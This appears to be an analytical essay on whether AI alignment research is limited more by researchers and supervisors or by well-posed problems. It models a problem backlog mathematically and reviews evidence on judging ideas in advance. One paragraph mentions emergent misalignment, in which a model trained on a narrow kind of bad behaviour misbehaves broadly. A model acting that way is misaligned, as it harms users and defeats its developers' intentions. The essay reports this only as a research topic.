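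The claim that research leadership is the main bottleneck prompted the 2024 interviews, but yams and colleagues found it only somewhat accurate. It applied mostly to middle-sized organisations, and even there managing people well often mattered more than deep insight. Several growing organisations wanted managers who could compromise, since their existing leaders already had enough research taste, the ability to tell in advance which problems and approaches will be worth the work. In a study from late 2025, research taste was perhaps the most important skill employers found missing. The two studies interviewed different people and didn't ask a fixed set of questions, so the difference may not reflect a real change.

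Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, also told the podcaster Haimes that mentorship was the main bottleneck in AI safety. But some of his figures seem to conflict with that. For one summer programme, 275 people applied to be mentors and MATS rejected about 80% of them. Kidd thought that at least 100 of those rejected, and maybe 150, were good enough. MATS passes their names to other programmes, so they may still mentor elsewhere. Mentoring someone for a few months is also a smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, so people willing to mentor may not have time to manage. Still, if that many good mentors are available, a shortage of places on training programmes must also be holding some people back.

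The shortage of engineers is more limited. In 2024 the large companies set a very high bar for software skills because new hires have to work in enormous codebases. Someone from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, said that one of the team's best-known papers would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. The same person said that managers were the most important role the team was hiring for. In 2025, MATS found that putting safety methods into commercial models takes senior engineers with years of industry experience, and that the companies mostly find them among their own staff. But employers expect to need less junior engineering within two to five years as AI systems take over the work.

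Money seems less scarce than either of these, though not everywhere. Kidd told Haimes that smaller funders struggle to find good projects that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) hasn't already funded. Kidd also thinks some deserving projects go unfunded, partly because their founders lack the contacts and references that funders rely on. Small organisations were generally short of money in 2024, and in 2025 some large organisations had senior staff with time to supervise more people but couldn't get approval for new posts.

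Neither study reports a shortage of computing power. This is weak evidence that there isn't one, because MATS asked about hiring, and a researcher who couldn't get enough computing time would have had little reason to mention it.

### A shortage of people who do two jobs

The scarce senior researchers both choose problems and supervise the work on them. A defender of the objection will argue that supervision is part of execution, so execution is the binding constraint. An opponent will reply that these people are valuable because they know what to work on, so the field lacks good problem formulation. The 2025 study doesn't settle the disagreement, because employers want both abilities in one person and MATS didn't ask which they would give up first.

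But the two readings lead to different predictions about a new problem, and the difference depends on how precise the problem is. As a simplified illustration, suppose a senior researcher has 40 hours a week for supervision and each junior needs five, so she can supervise eight people. If half of that time goes on deciding what the junior should try next and whether the last result meant anything, then problems precise enough to make that unnecessary would let her supervise sixteen. A well-posed problem therefore saves supervision time, the scarcest input, even if the field already has hundreds of vaguer problems.

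A loose agenda adds to supervisors' work, because someone senior has to read it, decide whether it is any good, and turn it into tasks a junior can do. Supervisors are already overstretched, so another speculative agenda makes things slightly worse. This may be partly why funders and small organisations didn't want more of them.

The value of writing a new problem also depends on who writes it. If the senior researcher spends two months on it, her juniors get less supervision for two months, so her formulation has to be very good to make up for that. If a theorist who supervises nobody writes it, it takes almost nothing away from anyone else's work. The objection therefore applies most to experienced supervisors who would rather write agendas, and least to people who can write precise problems but were never going to manage a team.

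Most employers said in late 2025 that they still preferred iterators, but MATS suggests that training people who can set agendas may be worth more to the field as a whole than training people to work on existing ones. Most of the technical organisations also expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems do more of the routine experimental work. But when MATS asked about future needs in 2024, the answers showed no consistent trend, and it hasn't formally checked how well the 2024 study held up. Teichman's impression is that the companies now want someone between a connector and an iterator, or at least iterators with exceptional research taste.

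### Do more people speed up anyone's agenda?

The comparison so far has assumed that more people would get through the existing problems faster. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, argued that this is mostly false for highly skilled alignment researchers. He wrote that they don't seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many of them wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time.

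Soares observed that when someone with enough vision to lead research arrives, they almost always set off in a new direction. He named five researchers with their own agendas, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and thought none of them sped up the others. He thought operational support and the occasional like-minded colleague might make one of them twice as fast, but his own attempts to get several potential leaders to work in the same direction had failed.

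He didn't think anyone was doing anything wrong. The space of possible approaches is very large, most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them, and two people with good intuitions rarely have the same one. But he worried about time. In his deliberately crude model, every vision succeeds, but only after 30 years of study, so the first solution arrives 30 years after the first visionary started, however many others join later.

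Several replies disputed the assumption that each vision takes a fixed 30 years. If the time each vision needs is random, exponentially distributed with an average of 30 years, then the first success among n independent visions takes 30/n years on average. Ten people working separately would do as well as ten people who stacked perfectly. Another commenter pointed out that Soares's worry still applies if every vision needs some minimum time. With a minimum of 10 years and the same average of 30, the expected wait is 10 + 20/n years, which is 14 years for five visions, 11 for twenty, and never less than 10 for any number.

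Others thought that most research directions fail, and that nobody can tell which will until someone tries them. On this view, extra visionaries raise the chance that at least one of them is pursuing a direction that works. If each direction had an independent 5% chance of working, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten would work. Failed attempts can also help, because a newcomer can read about them and choose a more direct approach.

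Some commenters suspected the cause was social. One argued that academic researchers have to build on earlier work to get published, while alignment forums reward people for inventing their own formalisms. Another thought Soares's failed attempts to combine researchers showed only that coordinating people is hard and that good researchers are often not good managers. The second view fits what MATS later heard about the shortage of people who can supervise.

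Soares's argument weakens premise 1 less than it first seems to, because the interviewees who asked for fifty more people wanted iterators. Iterators can work through a list of experiments that somebody else has drawn up, and Soares's argument is compatible with more iterators getting more done. But if he is right about potential leaders, adding them to existing agendas won't do much to reduce the backlog, and each one who joins gives up the direction she would have opened. One commenter said that most people he or she met in the field believed they had to fit into someone else's idea of alignment research to get paid, and that they were mostly right. If Soares is right, the funders' preference for existing directions is a good policy for iterators but a wasteful one for connectors.

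The field may also have changed since 2023. The reviewers' *Methodology* page describes the agendas of 2025 as less "charisma-based" than before and organised more by type of solution. One of these agendas began with the surprising finding that training a model on a single narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, which researchers called emergent misalignment. Arb Research lists 17 pieces of work on it from a single year, including a paper from OpenAI, and estimates that 10 to 50 people were working on it. So researchers at different organisations can build on each other's work when they share a result they can all reproduce. These people took up a new problem even though plenty of older ones were available, but nobody knows what they would have achieved on the older ones.

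## What one more problem is worth when there is already a backlog

When researchers leave an old problem for a new one, as some of those who took up emergent misalignment presumably did, the field gains only the difference in value between the two. Under Premise 2, more of a plentiful input adds little. The amount it adds depends on how long the backlog is and how much better the best problems are than the rest. A small model can illustrate how much each factor matters, though its assumptions are very simple and its numbers are not estimates of anything in alignment.

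### The model

Suppose a field has M stated problems and K people, with K smaller than M. Each person works on one problem for a year. A problem's value, V, is what the field gains if someone works on it, and the values are independent draws from the same distribution. People can tell how valuable each problem is, so they work on the K most valuable ones.

Let p = K/M be the share of problems that somebody is working on, and let t be the value of the least valuable of those. A share p of all problems are worth more than t, so P(V > t) = p, which determines t.

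One more person takes the best problem that nobody is working on. In a large field, that problem is almost as good as the worst one already being worked on, so she adds about t.

One more formulation adds nothing if its value is below t, because nobody has a reason to switch to it. If its value is above t, the person on the worst problem drops it and takes the new one. The field gains V and loses t. Averaged over all the values the new problem could have, the gain is:

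> E[max(V − t, 0)] = p × (the average of V − t among problems better than t)

This is the *expected excess* over t. The first factor is the chance that the new problem is good enough for anyone to work on, and the second is how much it then improves on the problem it replaces.

The same quantity appears in the economics of search. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) considered someone choosing which closed boxes to open. Each box has an unknown reward and a fee for opening it, and she can keep only the best reward she finds. If there are no delays, another box is worth opening when the expected improvement on her best reward so far is greater than the fee. A lower reward counts as zero improvement, however low it is, because she would keep the one she has.

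In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop either of two technologies. The first costs 15 and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Allowing for interest, the first is worth 55.5 by itself and the second only 19.7. Yet the department does slightly better by trying the second first (56.3 against 55.9), because a saving of 240 would make the first unnecessary. Similarly, a new problem formulation that is poor on average can still be worth having if it has some chance of being very good.

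### A thousand problems and a hundred people

Let M = 1,000 and K = 100, so p = 0.1. The value of one more problem depends on how unequal the problems are, so it helps to compare two distributions.

In an *exponential* distribution with mean 1, P(V > v) = e⁻ᵛ, and the best 10 of the 1,000 problems hold about 6% of the total value. Setting e⁻ᵗ = 0.1 gives a threshold of t = ln 10 = 2.30. Values above any threshold exceed it by 1 on average, so a formulation adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. One person is therefore worth 2.30 / 0.10, or about 23 formulations.

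A *Pareto* distribution is much more unequal. With a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.5, P(V > v) = v⁻¹·⁵, and the best 10 problems hold about 22% of the value. Now t = 10^(2/3) = 4.64. A tenth of values exceed t, by an average of t/(1.5 − 1) = 9.28, so a formulation adds 0.93 and one person is worth 5 formulations.

With 500 people instead of 100, the threshold is lower and half of all new problems pass it.

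| Values | People | One more person adds | One more formulation adds | Formulations worth one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 23 |
| Pareto | 100 | 4.64 | 0.93 | 5 |
| Exponential | 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Pareto | 500 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1 |

The objection is strong when the backlog is long and its problems are similar in value, but weak when a few problems are worth far more than the rest or when the field has enough people to work through much of the backlog.

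The 500 can also be the number of problems finished over several years. If 100 people each finish one problem a year, they will finish 500 in five years, and a formulation written now only has to be better than the worst of those 500. The backlog is therefore much smaller relative to five years of work than to one. This ignores new problems that other people state in the meantime, and it counts a result in year five as much as one in year one.

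The estimates of alignment's backlog are too imprecise to show which row applies. If existing agendas have room for 7,000 people and the field has 600, p is about 0.09, close to the first two rows. If they have room for only 1,400 and the field has 1,200, p is about 0.86, and a formulation is worth more than a person under both distributions. So to judge what another problem is worth, even someone who accepts that problems outnumber people needs to know by how much.

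How unequal problems are in value matters as much and is harder to measure. Web search is one of the few fields with good data. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 1,500 experiments in which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, showed a change to some users and not others. A typical change did almost nothing, while the largest measured gain in the share of successful searches was about 24 times the standard deviation. The paper estimated tail exponents between 0.84 and 1.32 on four short-run measures of success, and about 4 on two long-run ones.

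With 1,000 problems and 100 people, one person would be worth about 3 formulations at an exponent of 1.32 and 30 at an exponent of 4. If the exponent is below 1, the average value is infinite and the model breaks down. Bing's engineers care more about the long-run measures, but these are the noisiest. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending their results even to newer software products, so the exponent for alignment problems could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

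### The average problem and the next one

Past successes are a poor guide to what the next formulation will add. In the exponential case with 100 people, the average problem under way is worth 3.30, and the next formulation adds 0.10. In the Pareto case, the figures are 13.9 and 0.93. Judging the next formulation by the average problem under way would overrate it by a factor of 33 in the first case and 15 in the second.

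The opposite mistake is to infer from a low *marginal value*, which is what one more unit adds, that the whole stock of problems contributes little. In this model, doubling both people and problems doubles the field's output. It follows that output equals the number of people times what one more person adds, plus the number of problems times what one more formulation adds:

- Exponential: 100 × 2.30 + 1,000 × 0.10 = 330
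- Pareto: 100 × 4.64 + 1,000 × 0.93 = 1,392

By this accounting, problem formulations contribute 30% of the output in the exponential case and two-thirds in the Pareto case. There, the formulations together contribute twice as much as the people, even though one person is worth five formulations, so both sides of the dispute could cite the same field as evidence.

The exchange rate of 23 formulations for one person doesn't measure how much work the formulations take, so a funder also needs to know how many a researcher can write in a year. Writing 23 loose questions in a year is easy, but they would probably be worse than the average problem already in the backlog. Few people could write 23 conjectures like the one about circuits in that time. In the Pareto case, five a year would be enough, which is more plausible for precise experimental questions than for conjectures.

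### When nobody can tell which problems are good

So far everyone in the model has known the value of each problem before starting. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, a study of how groups come up with ideas, lists four things that determine how good a group's best ideas are: the average quality of its ideas, their number, how much their quality varies, and how well the group can judge that quality. The model includes the first three and assumes that the group's judgment is perfect.

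If instead nobody can tell good problems from bad and people choose at random, each person produces an average value of 1 in the exponential case and 3 in the Pareto case, however many problems there are. A new formulation from the same distribution then adds nothing on average. A brilliant one has only about a one in ten chance of being picked, and a bad one is just as likely to be picked and waste someone's year. In the original model, bad formulations did no harm because everyone ignored them.

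Some economists describe research in general in similar terms. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, models new ideas as combinations of old ones and concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form. Jones builds on this, treating each combination as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw, and research as the evaluation of these recipes. N ingredients give 2ᴺ possible recipes, so 50 ingredients give more than a quadrillion. This is the purest form of premise 2, but stating a recipe takes no effort in the model, whereas stating an alignment problem well can take months.

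A new formulation also adds little when people can judge problems only roughly. Suppose they can tell whether a problem is in the better half of the backlog but can't rank the problems within that half. The 100 people then choose at random from 500 decent problems, and in the exponential case each produces 1.69 on average instead of 1. One more decent problem gives them 501 to choose from, with the same average quality, so it still adds nothing. A new formulation adds something only if people can recognise that it is better than the problems they would otherwise work on.

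Being able to rank problems is very valuable in itself. If 100 people choose problems perfectly instead of at random, their output rises from 100 to 330 in the exponential case. With random choice, the field would need 230 more people to match that. In the Pareto case, output rises from 300 to 1,392, which would otherwise take about 364 more people. If employers are right that research taste is scarce, that shortage could be limiting output more than a shortage of either people or problems. The value of a new formulation depends heavily on how well people can judge problems in advance, which is an empirical question.

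### When a problem brings people with it

The model has also kept the number of people fixed, which builds in premise 4. Suppose instead that each formulation brings in r person-years of work, on average, that the field wouldn't otherwise have had. If the newcomers can take whatever problem is best, each person-year adds about t, so a formulation now adds:

> E[max(V − t, 0)] + r × t

A formulation that takes a researcher a full year to write breaks even when this equals t, the value of the year's work she gave up. With 100 people, that requires r = 0.96 in the exponential case and r = 0.80 in the Pareto case. With 500 people, it requires r = 0.28 in the exponential case and r = 0 in the Pareto case.

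These figures are in person-years, so few recruits are needed if they stay. If a recruit stays for five years, the researcher in the hardest case breaks even when about one formulation in five brings somebody in. If the formulation takes a month to write instead of a year, the researcher breaks even at r = 0.04, or one extra person-year for every 25 formulations. In the Pareto case with 100 people, a formulation that takes a month breaks even without recruiting anyone.

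A mathematician who comes for one conjecture may have no interest in the rest of the backlog. If she works only on the problem that attracted her, she adds that problem's value rather than the threshold value t. The average problem is worth less than t (1 against 2.30 in the exponential case), so an average formulation that took a year to write is a net loss even if it is certain to bring in one such person for a year. A formulation that took a month can still break even if about one in ten brings somebody in.

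Recruits who need a lot of supervision add less than t, but the break-even points are low enough that recruitment could still determine whether one more problem is worth formulating, provided that precise problems attract people.

### Ideas as multipliers

Sivers's post on ideas and execution, which Mann (2008), in *Ideas, Execution, and the Rare Auteur*, dates to 2005, gives a different account of the relationship. Sivers multiplies a score for the idea by a price for its execution. Part of his scale, multiplied out, looks like this:

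| | So-so execution ($10,000) | Good execution ($100,000) | Great execution ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| So-so idea (5) | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Good idea (10) | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Great idea (15) | $150,000 | $1.5 million | $15 million |

A company in the middle of the table gains $500,000 from a great idea and $9 million from great execution, but only because Sivers spaced the two scales differently. Moving up one step multiplies the execution price by ten and the idea score by 1.5. Doubling either number doubles the result, so neither input alone is the constraint.

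The backlog model is compatible with Sivers's table because the table leaves out the number of ideas. A company already executing a good idea gains nothing from a second idea of the same quality, however well it executes. The model could include his multiplication by letting one researcher get twice as much as another out of the same problem. The field would then gain most from having its best researchers work on its best problems, and a formulation would be worth most if it were good enough for one of them to take up.

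Having more people also raises the value of one more problem, and vice versa, though the relationship is less simple than multiplying the two numbers. In the exponential case, going from 100 people to 500 raises the value of one more problem from 0.10 to 0.50. With 100 people, going from 1,000 problems to 2,000 raises the value of one more person from 2.30 to 3.00. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, found a similar dependence in a model of drug discovery and other searches through huge numbers of candidates. Researchers test the candidates in order of their predicted chance of success. Better predictions lead to success sooner, but the gains may not appear without heavy investment in testing. A funder who puts all the money into one input will therefore get less from each further dollar.

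### Problems that affect one another

The model adds up the values of separate problems, but alignment problems often depend on one another. Several may be competing ways to reach the same goal. In Weitzman's example, the department will use only one technology, so a second success is worth nothing. If the field needed only its best result, and could tell which problem would produce it, one more person would add nothing because somebody would already be working on that problem. One more formulation would still add a little, about 0.001 in the exponential case and 0.18 in the Pareto case.

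Problems can also depend on each other. If ten results are useless until someone solves an eleventh problem that nobody has stated, stating it is worth far more than a problem picked at random from the backlog. Dependence can also favour execution, because work on one problem often produces the next, as happened with the proofs about debate. In the Pareto case with 100 people, producing a new problem as well as a result raises a researcher's contribution for the year from 4.64 to 5.57.

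The model's biggest omission is that a new formulation can change what people believe about the old ones. In the model, a new formulation can move only one person, from the worst problem under way to a better one. Suppose a formulation shows that 30 of the 100 problems under way rest on a mistake and are worthless. The 30 people working on them can move to the next 30 problems in the backlog, which in the exponential case are worth about 65 in total. The field gains as much as if it had hired 30 more people. If even one formulation in 650 did this, the average formulation would be worth 0.20 instead of the model's 0.10.

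This effect can also be negative. If the formulation is persuasive but wrong, and the 30 people leave problems of average quality for the next 30 in the backlog, the field loses about 34.

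## Whether good problems are rare and can be recognised in advance

A persuasive formulation can help the field or mislead it, so it matters whether people can tell a good one from a bad one. Those who reject premise 3 because good formulations are rare must therefore argue both that the best formulations are worth far more than the typical one and that somebody can pick them out before doing the work.

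### How much better the best ones are

Some employers believe that good ideas are rare. One interviewee told MATS in 2024 that many "idea guys" don't have very good ideas, presumably after hearing a lot of them. But a team leader with her own agenda can easily mistake an idea that doesn't fit her plans for a bad one.

In 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that people weren't even trying to come up with ideas for very large alignment projects. The writer listed some that an organisation with a government's budget could attempt, such as paying an open-ended basic income to everyone who works only on alignment, or moving all alignment researchers to one place with free rent. A commenter added cheaper ones, including an office that would formalise other people's results. The writer suspected that nobody had published such a list before. One person could apparently write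 it without much trouble, which suggests that few people had looked for such ideas, not that good ones are hard to find. But these are ideas for spending money on the field rather than research problems, and several are impractical.

Other fields have data on how unevenly success is distributed. Stevens and Burley estimated in 1997 that companies go through more than 3,000 raw ideas for each commercial success. In medicine, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha counted citations to the papers that came out of 137,215 research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The median grant led to 116 citations and the average grant to 291, because a small number of grants led to far more citations than the rest. The average is 2.5 times the median, compared with 1.4 times in the exponential version of the backlog model and 1.9 times in the Pareto version.

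These figures probably overstate how unequal the ideas are. A grant can lead to thousands of citations because an excellent laboratory did the work, and a product can fail because nobody advertised it. Still, the first claim looks plausible for research in general. Geoffrey Irving of AISI has argued that a few ideas can transform a field, which would make alignment problems very unequal in value, but nobody has measured this.

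### Why an idea can feel scarcer than it is

Researchers' sense that a good idea is precious is weak evidence that it is. In *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) describes a young woman, Alice, who spends months on her first important-looking idea. Such ideas usually fail because somebody has already tried them, they have flaws she can't fix, or the problem never mattered much. But her idea may be the biggest intellectual achievement of her life, so she looks for reasons to keep going.

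Wentworth attributes Alice's attachment to her big idea to a belief that big ideas are scarce, which is reasonable given that she has had only one. He thinks most people can't switch off such an attachment. The usual advice is to admit the mistake quickly and move on, but he advises her to find more big ideas before she tries to give up the first.

He had made the same mistake twice. In high school he thought he had found an efficient way to factorise integers, a major open problem, and he remembers dismissing a step that didn't work as unimportant. Shortly after college he lost a couple of thousand dollars trading currencies on another big idea. Each time he found it easier to let go of an idea, and he became noticeably better at judging his own.

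Wentworth's claim that researchers can find more big ideas supports the objection less than it first appears to. He means ideas that *seem* to have high potential, and most of those fail in his account, so good ideas could still be rare. He also wants researchers to spend more time looking for ideas, which is the opposite of what the objection recommends. His argument is mainly a warning to individuals. It bears on the wider dispute only as a reason to discount the testimony of a researcher who insists that her formulation is too important to drop, since she may not have had many others.

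His experience also suggests that people can learn to recognise good ideas. He learned by pursuing ideas until they failed, which took months, not years, for the factorising algorithm. Someone who works on conjectures that may never be settled gets such correction much less often.

### Forty-three ideas carried out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts judge research ideas before anyone carries them out. It used ideas that experts had already scored in an earlier study. Researchers in natural language processing had written some of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the rest. All of them proposed new ways to prompt language models, on topics such as bias, coding and safety, and were meant to be feasible within three months.

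Si and colleagues then recruited experienced researchers, asked which topics they preferred, and gave each of them a random idea on one of those topics without revealing its source. Random assignment stopped people from choosing the ideas they thought best. The researchers could change details such as datasets but not the core method. Forty-three finished, each submitting code and a short paper. The 19 with an expert's idea worked for an average of 113 hours, and the 24 with a model's idea for 94. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote four or five reviews of each project.

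The table gives average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after execution. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the two kinds of idea in how much their scores changed. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least that large if execution affected both kinds equally.

| Measure | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
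| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.004 |

Before execution, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the experts' on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but none of those differences was significant when each project counted once. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the experts' ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, so the comparison by project is safer. The firm result is that the scores of the model's ideas fell much more than those of the experts' ideas. Worse execution is unlikely to explain this, because reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and the papers about equally faithful to the original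 ideas.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the first scores were misleading. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of a model's idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and added that it would be worth accepting at any conference if the experiments succeeded. After execution, almost every reviewer looked at the measured results, and many noticed weak comparisons or high running costs that nobody had mentioned before. Some ideas had also appealed to reviewers because of plans that the researchers later had to drop. One of the model's ideas impressed a reviewer because it included a study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher replaced that study with automatic scoring. Six of the model's ideas lost a human study, but excluding those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

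### Could the experts at least rank the ideas?

A funder also needs to know whether, within each group, the ideas that scored best beforehand did best afterwards. For the experts' ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. For the model's ideas it was −0.09. Across all the measures the correlations ran from −0.32 to 0.21, so Si and colleagues found almost no sign that experts could rank the ideas in advance.

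The sample is too small to show that they can't. With 19 ideas, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Also, only one person carried out each idea, so a good idea could score badly because that person had trouble with it, and even a perfect judge of ideas would then get some rankings wrong.

The projects also included few outstanding ideas, if any. Their average overall scores after execution were below 4, on a scale where 6 meant just good enough for a major AI conference. Experts who can't tell a 3 from a 4 might still recognise a 9. The claim that good formulations are recognisable is mostly about outstanding ideas, so these 43 projects hardly test it.

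A more basic difference is that the NLP ideas were proposed solutions, and nobody could know in advance whether they would work. A solution that doesn't work is worth little, but a problem can be worth stating even if the first five methods fail. To judge a problem, an expert has to ask whether an answer would matter and whether anyone could find one. She can often think through the first question without running an experiment, as ARC did when it asked what a verifier for circuits would be good for. Whether anyone could find an answer is as hard to predict as whether a new prompt will work.

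Alignment problems are also harder to judge because feedback can take longer. The NLP researchers could measure success on existing tests after about a hundred hours of work. Researchers who worry about systems that don't exist yet may wait years to learn whether they chose well, so they have had little chance to calibrate their judgement. But if a problem is stated in precise mathematical terms, a careful reader can find faults by working through it. Anyone who works out the expected number of bad inputs in Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture can see that it needs repair. Experts can probably judge well-posed problems better than they could judge the NLP proposals, but they are probably no better, or even worse, at judging loose agendas about systems more capable than people.

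A polished text can mislead a judge even when somebody has done the research. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) used 26 pairs of ideas, each pairing a version that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge given only the final text rated the untested version higher in ten pairs, and access to other papers didn't prevent this. The untested version might sometimes have been better, so these ratings weren't necessarily all mistakes. But Li and Chen also traced how eight research ideas developed and found that a specific result or paper prompted the decisive change in each, which is evidence that a judge who sees only the final text doesn't have.

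### Many ideas of the same kind

Scoring ideas one at a time can't show whether a large collection of them is repetitive. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared whole collections. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier studies that the paper had probably built on. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked for a new idea. They also used a language model, which they had checked against their own judgements, to sort all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they proposed.

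Between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas started from the observation that two bodies of work were disconnected and should be linked, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23–39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones. People more often replaced one faulty component or separated two things that earlier work had treated as one. When Chen and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in two of the models, both proposed even more links between existing work.

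Chen and colleagues measured the kinds of idea, not their quality, and a proposal to link two fields can be excellent. The comparison also favours people somewhat, because the human ideas had survived experiments, revision and peer review, while each model had one attempt. Even so, a backlog of 10,000 generated problems could contain far fewer distinct ones. If so, a formulation of a kind that the backlog lacks may be worth more than the backlog's size implies.

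### Buyers who could tell

Early judgement has worked better for household products. Kornish and Ulrich, in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, studied Quirky, a company that developed products from ideas submitted by the public. According to Bettencourt (2017), in *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?*, consumers saw the original descriptions of 160 products and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to buy each one. Products whose ideas scored one standard deviation higher later sold about 50% more.

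This result is strong because the consumers could tell better ideas from worse ones even among those Quirky had already picked from more than a hundred submissions a week. The consumers also did better than the experts, who rated the same ideas on how many units they expected to sell. While the study was under way, Kornish told the consultant Morwood that the seven experts disagreed with one another and didn't predict success. In Bettencourt's account of the published paper, the experts predicted sales fairly well but not other outcomes, such as the number of units sold.

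The consumers may have done better partly because about a hundred of them rated each idea. Their average could be less noisy than that of seven experts, even if each expert knew more than any consumer. If the ratings of any two judges had a correlation of only 0.1, the average ratings of two separate panels of seven would have a correlation of about 0.44, and those of two panels of a hundred about 0.92.

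Consumers also have an advantage because they decide whether a product sells. An alignment problem has no buyers. The nearest equivalent is probably the researchers who would use an answer, and a funder could ask thirty of them whether they would use it. But they would be judging whether researchers want the answer, and a problem can be important for reasons that few people understand yet.

Ratings have two further problems. *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End* (Kornish and Jones, 2021) reports that people gave higher ratings to ideas described in more words. A long essay on a vague worry could therefore be rated above a conjecture that fits in a paragraph. Kornish and Ulrich also found that their students' ideas got higher ratings when they resembled many other students' ideas. If that also holds in research, the new problems that panels rate highest are often ones that someone else would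 soon have stated anyway, so ratings overstate their counterfactual value.

### What grant reviewers can see

The scores that expert panels give to grant applications are a much larger record of early judgements. Li and Agha used NIH grants to test whether those scores predict results. The best score is 0, and the NIH mostly funds applications in order of score until the money runs out. Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had judged in the same year, and controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants, degrees and institutions. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work.

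The panels were best at predicting exceptional research. A score ten points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%, and scores predicted such papers most strongly among the best-rated applications. Lars Lefgren, an economist not involved in the study, concluded in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

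Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best fifth of applications and then choose among them at random.

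Both analyses can be right. Fang and colleagues also found that each one-point improvement in score went with about 9.6 more citations. Ten points would bring 96, a third of the average for all the NIH grants. But citations vary so widely between grants that a difference of this size explains very little about any one of them. A funder learns almost nothing from the score of a single application, but will do noticeably better choosing a thousand applications by score than at random. Even Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest.

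This is more encouraging for the reply to the objection than the NLP experiment, because reviewers seem better at spotting exceptional proposals than at ranking merely good ones. But the NIH panels read applications of up to 25 pages that included a method and named the applicant. Li and Agha could control for the applicant's record but not for the quality of the plan, so some of what reviewers recognised was probably good preparation for execution. Both analyses cover only funded grants, so neither shows how many excellent applications the panels turned down.

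How a funder combines the scores also affects which ideas get funded. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that agencies usually average them, while novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. An application with scores of 9, 9, 3 and 2 out of 10 averages 5.75 and loses to one with four 6s, even though the first may be far more likely to change a field. Adding judges makes the average more reliable but doesn't solve this problem. If most of the value lies in a few extraordinary formulations, a funder should perhaps give more weight to an enthusiastic minority of judges.

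### What poor judgement does to the value of a new problem

The backlog model can show how much it matters whether people can recognise good problems in advance. There are again 1,000 problems and 100 people, but now people see only part of the difference between a problem's value and the average. If the average is 1 and they see a tenth of the difference, a problem worth 11 looks as if it were worth 2. They choose the problems that look best, and each estimate is right on average.

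| Share of the difference that people can see | Formulations worth one person (exponential) | Formulations worth one person (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23 | 5 |
| Half | 33 | 8 |
| A tenth | 113 | 34 |

Even very unequal values don't make up for poor judgement. With judgement at a tenth, a formulation in the Pareto case is worth less, relative to a person, than one in the exponential case with perfect judgement. The NLP and NIH correlations are mostly 0.2 or lower, which would suggest that the bottom row applies. But luck and the quality of execution lower those correlations, so people can probably judge an idea's value better than the figures suggest. For a precise mathematical problem, assuming judgement at a half may not be too optimistic.

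Premise 3 is therefore roughly right about a new formulation that is published only as text. The formulation may be much better than the backlog, but few people will be able to tell. Its author can change this by working on the problem for a few weeks before publishing it. If she solves a special case or shows that a tempting shortcut fails, readers get some of the evidence that the reviewers of the 43 NLP ideas got only after somebody had done a hundred hours of work.

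## Whether precise problems bring in researchers who would not otherwise come

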